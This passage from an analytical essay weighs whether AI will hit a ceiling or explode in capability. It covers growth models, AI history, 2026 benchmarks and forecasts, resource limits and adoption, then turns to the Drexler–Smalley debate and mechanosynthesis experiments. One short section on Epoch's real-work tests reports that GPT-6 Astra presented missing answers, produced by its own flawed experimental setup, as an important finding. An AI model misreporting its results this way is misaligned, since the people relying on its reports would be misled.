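|---|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people | 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.4 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
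| AI, with λ = 0.8 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | Under 5 years |

Progress does not stop in any of these cases, even where there is no explosion.

Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, illustrates the reply. Chip density rose about three-million-fold, while the research needed to double it rose 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers could have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work. However, programs cannot build a chip factory through research alone, and the ratio of gains to added difficulty may be less favourable in AI research than it was in chip design.

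*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers that ratio for AI software. Progress can be both rapid and sustained only if each successive doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Estimates from several areas of software suggest that it usually does. Forethought estimates a roughly even chance that AI research would accelerate in this way. If it did not, the first AI researchers might build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors might then manage only a 1.5-fold improvement, and progress would slow.

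Ord points out an important limitation of these models, which is that they describe AI doing the same work with less computing power, not AI becoming more intelligent. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have an idea that a better researcher would. Ord still regards the models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on increasing its own intelligence whenever that brought greater gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from intelligence by modelling research as a set of tasks that AI gradually becomes able to do. The tasks AI cannot yet do could become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described.

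Ord also found that growth towards infinity in a finite time, which many models predict, is harder to achieve than they imply. It requires the time between one generation of AI and the next to shrink rapidly towards zero. Once developers can no longer shorten that time, the most explosive phase ends. But this is no reason to expect a stall. If each generation took six months and was twice as capable as the last, AI would improve a millionfold in ten years.

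The replies on bottlenecks are less conclusive. In the discussion of Harris's summary, one commenter argued that the inputs to AI can substitute for one another, so developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that slow experiments in some fields would not prevent rapid progress overall, because mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could still advance quickly. This is a good argument about technology as a whole, but it is weak when applied to a single technology that depends on laboratory work. Even great progress in mathematics would not produce an assembler if the necessary experiments remained slow.

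Whether progress in games looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. In the standard system, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that intelligence could explode on one scale and grow steadily on another, and he asked for a scale that fits the ordinary idea of intelligence. There is no agreed scale, which weakens both Thorstad's claim about linear gains and Chalmers's thesis about proportionate ones.

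Whether we should demand extraordinary evidence for an intelligence explosion depends on how implausible it was to begin with. Thorstad thought it should be uncontroversial that the idea is false. Many experts now take the possibility seriously, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Chan, Winter and colleagues. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns or more fundamental constraints to prevent an explosion.

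### Resource limits

A resource limit exists when people know how to make progress but lack enough of something they need, such as energy, materials, money or time. This differs from diminishing returns, where the next idea is hard to find. In AI, chips and electricity are the obvious candidates for such a limit.

Some limits restrict the size of a project, while others restrict its speed. If a machine needs more energy than the world can generate, nobody can run it until the supply grows. If it needs a factory that takes five years to build, the project can still succeed, but it will take years even with more research. Thorstad used chip-making to illustrate several limits. Packing in more transistors takes more power, which overheats the circuit, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are also only about ten times as wide as an atom. Money can pay for better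 cooling and more factories, but the size of atoms is a physical limit on the design.

Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, and accepted that the growth of AI might too. But he thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI more intelligent than people, and that such AI would probably find new ways to exploit energy. A shortage also raises prices, which gives people a reason to find more of the resource or use less of it. Resource limits are therefore more likely to delay a technology than to stop it forever, unless the shortage is so severe that nobody can build even the first working version.

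## Whether artificial intelligence has proved harder than expected

For most of its history, AI was the standard example of a technology that proved harder than its inventors expected. Researchers promised human-level machines within a generation, missed the date and lost much of their funding. An observer in 1975 or 1990 could reasonably have thought the field had stalled. By late 2026 the record looked very different, though AI still failed at some ordinary work and developers were short of chips and power.

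### Early promises and funding collapses

In 1955 four American researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. An IBM computer beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

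Hubert Dreyfus attacked early hopes for artificial intelligence in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time applied explicit rules to isolated facts. Dreyfus argued that people instead see at once which facts matter, because they have practical skills and a sense of context that nobody can write down as rules. He concluded that success on simple problems was no sign of progress on hard ones, and compared it to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

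Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised. He emphasised the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for programs that solved toy problems by trying possibilities to work on real ones. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are nearly three million billion ways to play the next ten moves, and each further move multiplies that number by about 35.

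Britain then ended support for AI at all but a few universities, and the American military's research agency cut its AI funding at about the same time. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. These were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Researchers call these periods of lost funding "AI winters".

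Both AI winters were delays that began with technical difficulty, when one method had reached its limits, and lasted longer because funders withdrew. Dreyfus and Lighthill were largely right about the programs they examined, but later researchers found ways around both objections. Modern AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules that Dreyfus thought impossible to specify. A program that has learned which moves look promising can also ignore most of the possibilities that worried Lighthill.

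In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs, and its win set off the present boom in artificial intelligence. The change was easy to miss. In 2013 the novelist Bruce Sterling wrote for Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists and writers, that the singularity was "just not happening". He thought machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and that a singularity had no business model.

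### Vinge's symptoms of failure

In the notes for his 2007 talk at the Long Now Foundation, Vinge described how an Age of Failed Dreams would unfold. Programmers never learn to use the growing power of hardware, and their largest projects fail. Customers stop wanting better computers, so manufacturers slow down. Research that depends on new computers then stagnates, and neither human-level AI nor assemblers arrive. Vinge still thought a singularity was more likely, but his scenario is specific enough to compare with events.

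Large software projects still fail. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk gives the FBI, air traffic control and the American tax service as examples. In 2011 the British government began to dismantle an electronic health records programme after spending billions of pounds on it. But Vinge specifically predicted more and more spectacular failures in projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware. The training runs behind large AI models are now the most ambitious projects of this kind, and they have worked.

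Vinge expected software to remain the work of software engineers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Vinge's expectation still partly holds, because engineers direct and review the work.

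He also predicted disasters in fully automated systems, such as a bug that sends a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. That has not happened, but human controllers still direct air traffic, so his prediction remains untested. Driverless vehicles have spread slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a forecast that they will still be limited in 2030, and lists cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation as barriers.

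Demand for hardware has risen, contrary to Vinge's scenario. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, fell 9.2 per cent on 5 November 2026. But Ghosts in the Machine's *Nvidia Sheds $450BN; Nasdaq's Worst Day in 19 Months* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that Democratic governors would slow the construction of data centres. Those fears were about whether companies would have somewhere to put the chips, not whether anyone could use them.

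Transistors are shrinking more slowly as chip-makers run into the physical limits and factory costs that Thorstad described. This looks like another of Vinge's symptoms, but in his scenario manufacturers slow down because they lack customers, with no evident physical barrier. Today's chip-makers have plenty of customers.

Vinge expected basic research in materials science to stagnate, partly because it would lack new computers. Many fields do now need more effort for each advance, but not because of a shortage of better computers. AI also now does some basic research. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two developers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

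Vinge also imagined very large databases without the software to exploit them, but developers now train language models on such collections of text. The absence of assemblers fits Vinge's list, but he explained it by the failure of AI. His scene of ageing enthusiasts asking where the singularity had gone is set in 2040, so he could still be right about the outcome, although the chain of causes he described has not begun.

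### Measures of progress in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI into one scale. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, whereas it would have leveled off if AI were stalling. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of that trend. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A single index can hide uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier version of the scores, giving GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where an earlier Claude model scored 167. Progress has also reached tasks that need long planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its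 basic difficulty.

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a program to work out unfamiliar games without instructions. François Chollet, who is sceptical about an intelligence explosion, co-founded the organisation that created ARC-AGI-3.

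High test scores can mislead because developers sometimes train models for a particular test, which they cannot do when nobody knows the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. It is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. In September, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

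AI has also begun to do the research that improves AI, which Good's argument requires. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers one company, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentage. Progress may also have sped up by less than a quarter, because the remaining tasks may be bottlenecks.

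### Forecasts compared with results

Whether AI has been harder than expected depends on whose expectations count. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasters included the public, AI researchers, company leaders and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting world events.

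| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
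| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

The task lengths in the table are the times a skilled person would need. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that events that company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

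Todd traced some of these errors to misunderstanding steady progress on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent. Someone who expects a score of 10 per cent to rise by only two points in the next step will be far too cautious. Todd had also put too much weight on the slower trend from before 2024.

Bold forecasts have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 came true. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad on time, in 2025. It did not make radiologists obsolete, surpass every human by the end of 2025, join the workforce as agents that year or write 90 per cent of code on schedule. This fits Todd's findings, because the loudest predictions usually come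 from the most optimistic people. A missed date may also mean only a short delay. By September 2026, for example, Claude was writing 90 per cent of Anthropic's own code.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It depicted AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the transition would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's own contribution to research, they expect it to take longer because computing power and research staff will grow more slowly.

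The forecasts from around 2000 have had mixed results. Yudkowsky's target of 2010 passed without smarter-than-human AI. Kurzweil expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted with a person and an OpenAI model at the same time, and took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, so a stricter test might give a different result. Vinge's range runs to 2030 and Moravec's date for human-level machines is 2040, so both forecasts could still prove right.

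### Work that AI still does badly

Tests with definite answers may exaggerate how close AI is to replacing skilled workers. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

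The mistakes were often failures of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Another model produced a graph too cluttered to understand, even though it had received many examples of Epoch's style.

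A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the latest from Anthropic and OpenAI, had still not met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

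These tests are strong evidence that advanced AI had not fully arrived by November 2026, but weaker evidence of a lasting obstacle, because the best average rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month. Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude could already do it acceptably most of the time, and a test that drops such tasks will always show AI failing at those that remain.

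AI also makes mistakes that seem absurd given what else it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and each model was asked every question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but the calculated chance that a model would get all four variants right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged only 85.8 per cent.

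Even so, 85.8 per cent is higher than random mistakes would produce. A model with a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The errors therefore cluster in particular kinds of question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to give computers an adult's skill at intelligence tests than a one-year-old's perception.

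People make mistakes on these questions too. When Kelly and colleagues gave people one question from each set, they answered 90.8 per cent correctly, less than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody measured how often one person would get 16 right in a row. The researchers also selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes AI look worse than a random selection would. The results show that the best models have specific weaknesses, but not that people are more reliable.

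### Chips, memory, electricity and money

Progress could also slow because developers cannot get enough computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year, but in 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Memory is also scarce. The market research firm IDC estimated in late 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity.

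The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. It listed slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on growth. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be almost a hundred times as large after five years. Doubling the electricity supply to data centres could not support that growth unless chips became far more efficient, so growth in computing power will probably slow further.

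Such a slowdown would not stop progress, because developers also find ways to get more from the same chips. It would matter most if they have depended mainly on buying more chips. In that case, part of the recent pace came from a rapid expansion that cannot continue for long.

AI developers may run short of money before they run short of electricity. According to Ghosts in the Machine, Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on computing in its latest reported quarter, up from 48 per cent. The chip company Broadcom agreed to absorb up to $43 billion of losses if Anthropic defaults on a $63 billion lease of chips. If investors lost confidence, such deals would be harder to make, and developers would have to buy fewer chips.

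AI funding could therefore collapse again. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) argues that the way innovations spread through networks can produce chaotic cycles of boom and bust. A crash could delay the next generation of models by years, but it would not undo what AI can already do. AI companies now have paying customers, who would still want the existing models. AI funding in the 1970s, by contrast, came largely from governments, which had little useful technology to show for it.

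### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's capabilities may improve quickly and still change the world slowly. As Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they still considered AI important, comparing it to electricity, the car and the internet, which transformed societies but took time to do so.

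The slides for Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* divide the development and adoption of AI into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor that uses AI. Some people start using the products, and society eventually adapts to them. Narayanan emphasised the gap between models and products, and warned that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. A record score on FrontierMath is evidence of progress in the first stage, but it is little help in predicting how fast the others will go.

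In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They found this strange, because a single product update should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, a single mathematical breakthrough does not refute their position. This makes their position hard to test over a few months, and they acknowledge that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

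Evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Adoption has been slower in healthcare, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that systems which match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. High rates of use may be weak evidence of deeper change, because asking a chatbot for help does not require the reorganisation that using AI to diagnose patients does.

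*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two views of the pace of AI adoption. One is that more capable AI might learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that delay its own use, which would make electricity and the internet poor precedents. The other is that regulation, liability, organisational change and infrastructure will cause delays however capable AI becomes. The absence of large economic effects so far could mean that adoption is slow, or it could be the early part of a "J-curve", in which productivity stays flat while firms reorganise and then rises.

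The disagreement depends largely on what causes the delays. If firms do not know how to use AI, better AI can teach them, but it cannot shorten the wait when a regulator requires three years of patient data.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens agrees that tests often fail to measure usefulness and that institutions change slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) also accepts that institutions adopt AI slowly, but predicts that AI agents will improve suddenly once they work in settings where they can reliably check their results. The paper concedes that if their success rate rises smoothly instead, the evidence will favour Narayanan and Kapoor.

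AI companies are an important exception to slow adoption because they don't need an outside regulator's approval to use their own models for research, and their staff already know the technology well. Hospitals could therefore take a decade to adopt AI while Anthropic and OpenAI used it to build much more capable successors. The AI that hospitals eventually adopted would then be very different from the AI they first considered.

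### Which versions of the claim survive

Computers can do original intellectual work. One program helped settle a question mathematicians had worked on since 1859, which required more than repeating what it had read. AI has taken longer than was promised in the 1950s and 1960s, and longer than Yudkowsky's target, but it has progressed faster than most recent forecasts predicted.

Even so, the human abilities that AI still lacks may be unusually hard to reproduce. AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as proving a theorem, writing a program or playing a game, because a model can then practise and improve without a human teacher. No comparable check exists for whether a research plan is worthwhile or a graph is clear, so developers have to rely more on human examples and opinions. This may hold AI close to the level of the people who supply them.

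The most plausible way for AI to stall soon after reaching human level is for its judgement to stop improving. AI has not stopped at human level in chess, Go or mathematics, so a general ceiling on intelligence at that level looks unlikely. A ceiling on judgement alone, which would be one of Chalmers's correlation obstacles, remains possible. AI might far surpass people at proving theorems and writing programs but only equal them at deciding what is worth doing. Whether that prevented superintelligence would depend on how much of AI research needs judgement. Many ideas for improving AI are easy to check by training a model and measuring its performance, so rapid progress might continue even if AI's judgement remained no better than a person's.

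Resource limits could also slow AI, but the point at which they did so would have no connection with human ability. A shortage of electricity would slow AI at whatever level it had reached when the shortage began. A shortage in late 2026 would have left AI well ahead of people in some kinds of work and behind them in others.

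## Whether molecular assemblers can be built

Nobody has built a molecular assembler. For most of the time since Drexler proposed one, people argued about whether chemistry would allow it, with few experiments to go by. Work in 2025 and 2026 partly answered that question by showing that a machine can make and break chosen chemical bonds just by moving molecules into position, but so far only slowly, at very low temperatures and a few atoms at a time.

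### Drexler's design

After *Engines of Creation*, Drexler worked out the physics of assemblers in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. The arm in his design has to be stiff and ends in a reactive tip, a molecule that readily forms new bonds. The arm repeats a bonding operation at new sites. One arm is far too slow to make anything large, so a great many work at the same time.

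The 2003 exchange between Drexler and Smalley that Baum introduced includes Drexler's drawing of one such operation. A double bond holds a carbon atom to the tip, and the arm transfers the atom in three movements:

1. It brings the tip down on a reactive spot, where the carbon atom bonds to the unfinished object.
2. It twists the tip by a quarter turn, which breaks one half of the double bond.
3. It pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon atom behind.

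In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and chemists look for conditions in which most collisions give the right product. Drexler's machine would bring together only the molecules that should react, at a chosen angle. The force of the machine's arm could also drive a reaction that would not happen by itself, according to Freitas's book *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. By changing tips, the machine could form several kinds of bond, whereas the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, forms only one.

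Heat limits how precisely an arm can work, because it makes the tip vibrate. The size of the vibration depends on the temperature and on how stiff the arm is:

typical wobble = √(k_B × T ÷ stiffness).

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, a sideways force of a billionth of a newton moves the tip by a tenth of a nanometre. At room temperature, about 300 K, the wobble of such an arm is

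√(1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 ÷ 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres.

Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the tip would have to stray by half that distance, or six times its typical wobble, to end up closer to the wrong site. The following table assumes that the wobble follows a bell curve in both horizontal directions.

| Stiffness of the arm | Temperature | Typical wobble | Chance of straying that far |
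|---|---|---|---|
| 1 newton per metre | 300 K | 0.064 nm | 1 in 7 |
| 5 newtons per metre | 300 K | 0.029 nm | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10 newtons per metre | 300 K | 0.020 nm | 1 in 150 million |
| 1 newton per metre | 77 K | 0.033 nm | 1 in 1,600 |

Doubling the stiffness from 5 to 10 newtons per metre makes this error about 12,000 times rarer, which is why Drexler wanted to build his machines from diamond and similar materials. Cooling also helps, and most experimenters have worked at low temperatures. But a tip in exactly the right place can still form the wrong bond, however stiff it is.

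Speed is a separate problem. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² carbon atoms, so a single tip that placed one atom a second would need 1.6 million billion years to build it. Drexler expected each device to carry out about a million operations a second, but at that rate one device would still need 1.6 billion years.

Making a gram in a day would take about 580 billion devices working in parallel. If each device contained a billion atoms, together they would weigh only about a hundredth of a gram. An assembler that copied itself once a day could produce that many in 39 days. Without self-copying, or some other very cheap way to make the devices, the design could not manufacture anything big enough to see.

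### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He was a leading promoter of nanotechnology, and reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into the field. But in September 2001 he published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in Scientific American, in which he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

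Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby. In an ordinary reaction, 5 to 15 atoms move together in a space about a nanometre across. He thought a robot would have to control every one of them, with a separate manipulator for each. But manipulators are also made of atoms, and so many would not fit at the reaction site. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the manipulator holding it, so the robot often could not release it in the right place.

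Drexler and several colleagues replied that year, and Freitas and Merkle developed the reply in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single tip the other, while the bonds inside each reactant keep its atoms together. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had already used a microscope's tip to join a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. Freitas and Merkle accepted that some reactions would fail because the tip would not let go, but saw no reason why all of them should. The ribosome, for example, adds one amino acid after another to a growing protein without getting stuck to it.

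In 2003 Drexler wrote Smalley two open letters. In the second, he complained that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective" in changing how people saw the issue. In December, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of four letters between them, beginning with Drexler's first open letter. In that letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He said he had always proposed to position reactive molecules, not to grip single atoms, and that assemblers needed "Smalley fingers" no more than enzymes and ribosomes do.

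Smalley welcomed this as an admission that fingers could not work, and turned to the comparison with enzymes. He asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make wood, flesh and bone, but not silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. Smalley concluded that a machine that used water could not make most of the materials that modern technology depends on, while one that did not would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

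Drexler answered that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together. Keeping molecules apart until they were supposed to meet would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond by ordinary methods, some of which deposit a solid from a reactive gas. Positional control would let a machine direct the same reactions to chosen sites.

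In his last letter, Smalley conceded that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but he expected the wrong reaction most of the time. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He argued that controlling the rest would take something like an enzyme, which would again require a liquid.

### What the letters settled

In their letters, Drexler and Smalley agreed that an assembler could not work by gripping every atom with a separate "finger." Drexler's design does not use such fingers, so this objection does not apply to it.

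The ribosome is weaker evidence for molecular assemblers than Drexler's side hoped. It builds molecules precisely by bringing parts together in order, so such machines are possible. But it works in water and makes only proteins, and Smalley was asking whether a machine could work without water or make other materials.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water around them. Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that an enzyme from the pig pancreas works in organic solvents that contain almost no water. But the comparison between assemblers and enzymes still failed, because no known enzyme makes a silicon crystal in any liquid.

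Freitas and Merkle also argued that a single workable design would prove assemblers possible, while a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every design. The logic is right, but a design proves this only once its reactions are known to work. In 2008 they went some way towards supplying such a design. diyhpl.us' *molecular manufacturing* summarises their proposal for a minimal set of nine tools, using only carbon, hydrogen and germanium, that could build diamond of any size and copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle calculated the energies of 328 reaction steps and 354 side reactions that might spoil them. They expected the steps to be highly reliable at 80 K and moderately reliable at room temperature. This was a much more specific answer to Smalley than any of the letters, but all of it came from computer simulation.

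In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council found that self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without guidance, can produce simple materials and devices. It thought self-assembly alone was unlikely to produce complex ones, because the chance of an error rises with the number of parts.

The committee agreed with neither Drexler nor Smalley about manufacturing by guiding reactions to chosen sites. It concluded that theorists could calculate how such a system might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict its range of reactions, error rate, speed or energy efficiency. It did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended experiments to test the theoretical models. Researchers now have early measurements of the range of reactions and the error rate, but they are still far from testing Drexler's claims about speed.

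### Moving atoms before 2025

Most of the experiments use a scanning probe microscope, which moves a sharp tip across a surface and measures either an electric current or a force between the two. The tip can also move atoms. In 1989, researchers at IBM used one to spell out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. But xenon forms no strong bonds with the surface it rests on, and an assembler has to work with atoms that bond strongly.

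In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University pressed a microscope tip gently against a silicon surface cooled to about 80 K and pulled out a single chosen atom without disturbing its neighbours. They also put an atom back into a gap. They applied no voltage, so the force of the tip alone broke and made the bonds.

In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues, also at Osaka, did something similar at room temperature. They pressed a silicon-coated tip against a surface covered with tin atoms until an atom from the tip changed places with one in the surface. In about an hour and a half they wrote the letters "Si" with about a dozen silicon atoms, or roughly one atom every eight minutes. The method is more practical than Oyabu's because it needs no cooling, but it can't build upwards because it only swaps one atom for another in a flat layer.

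The most useful technique so far is hydrogen-removal lithography, which researchers use to make experimental electronic devices. They cover a silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen, then use electrons from the tip to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. The exposed spots are reactive, so molecules of a gas such as phosphine stick only there. Phosphine leaves phosphorus atoms in the silicon, and physicists have used this to make transistors from single atoms. The technique works at room temperature and can remove dozens of hydrogen atoms a second, far faster than mechanical methods. Zyvex Labs, a Texas company whose founder set out in 1997 to develop assemblers, has sold a machine for the technique since 2022.

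But hydrogen-removal lithography is not mechanosynthesis, because an electric current removes the hydrogen. The gas molecules also land at random angles, which limits how precisely the method can add material. According to Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, researchers have achieved atomically precise placement with only a few gases and elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

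### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to manufacture products with atomic precision. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of its papers. The company's researchers started from a weakness of ordinary probe microscopes. Nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, so a chemist using it as a tool cannot expect it to react the same way twice.

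The researchers solved this by reversing the microscope's usual arrangement. They build on a flat silicon crystal at the end of the moving probe, and tall molecules on the opposite surface serve as the tips. Each molecule can both image the crystal and react with it, and the molecules are all the same because chemists made them to a known design. After using up one molecule, the researchers move to the next and return to the same spot on the crystal.

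Each molecule has a small cage, shaped like a fragment of diamond, that stands on three legs. At the top, a germanium atom holds two carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon highly reactive. The researchers then set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together, moving them a twentieth of a nanometre closer on each attempt until a reaction occurs.

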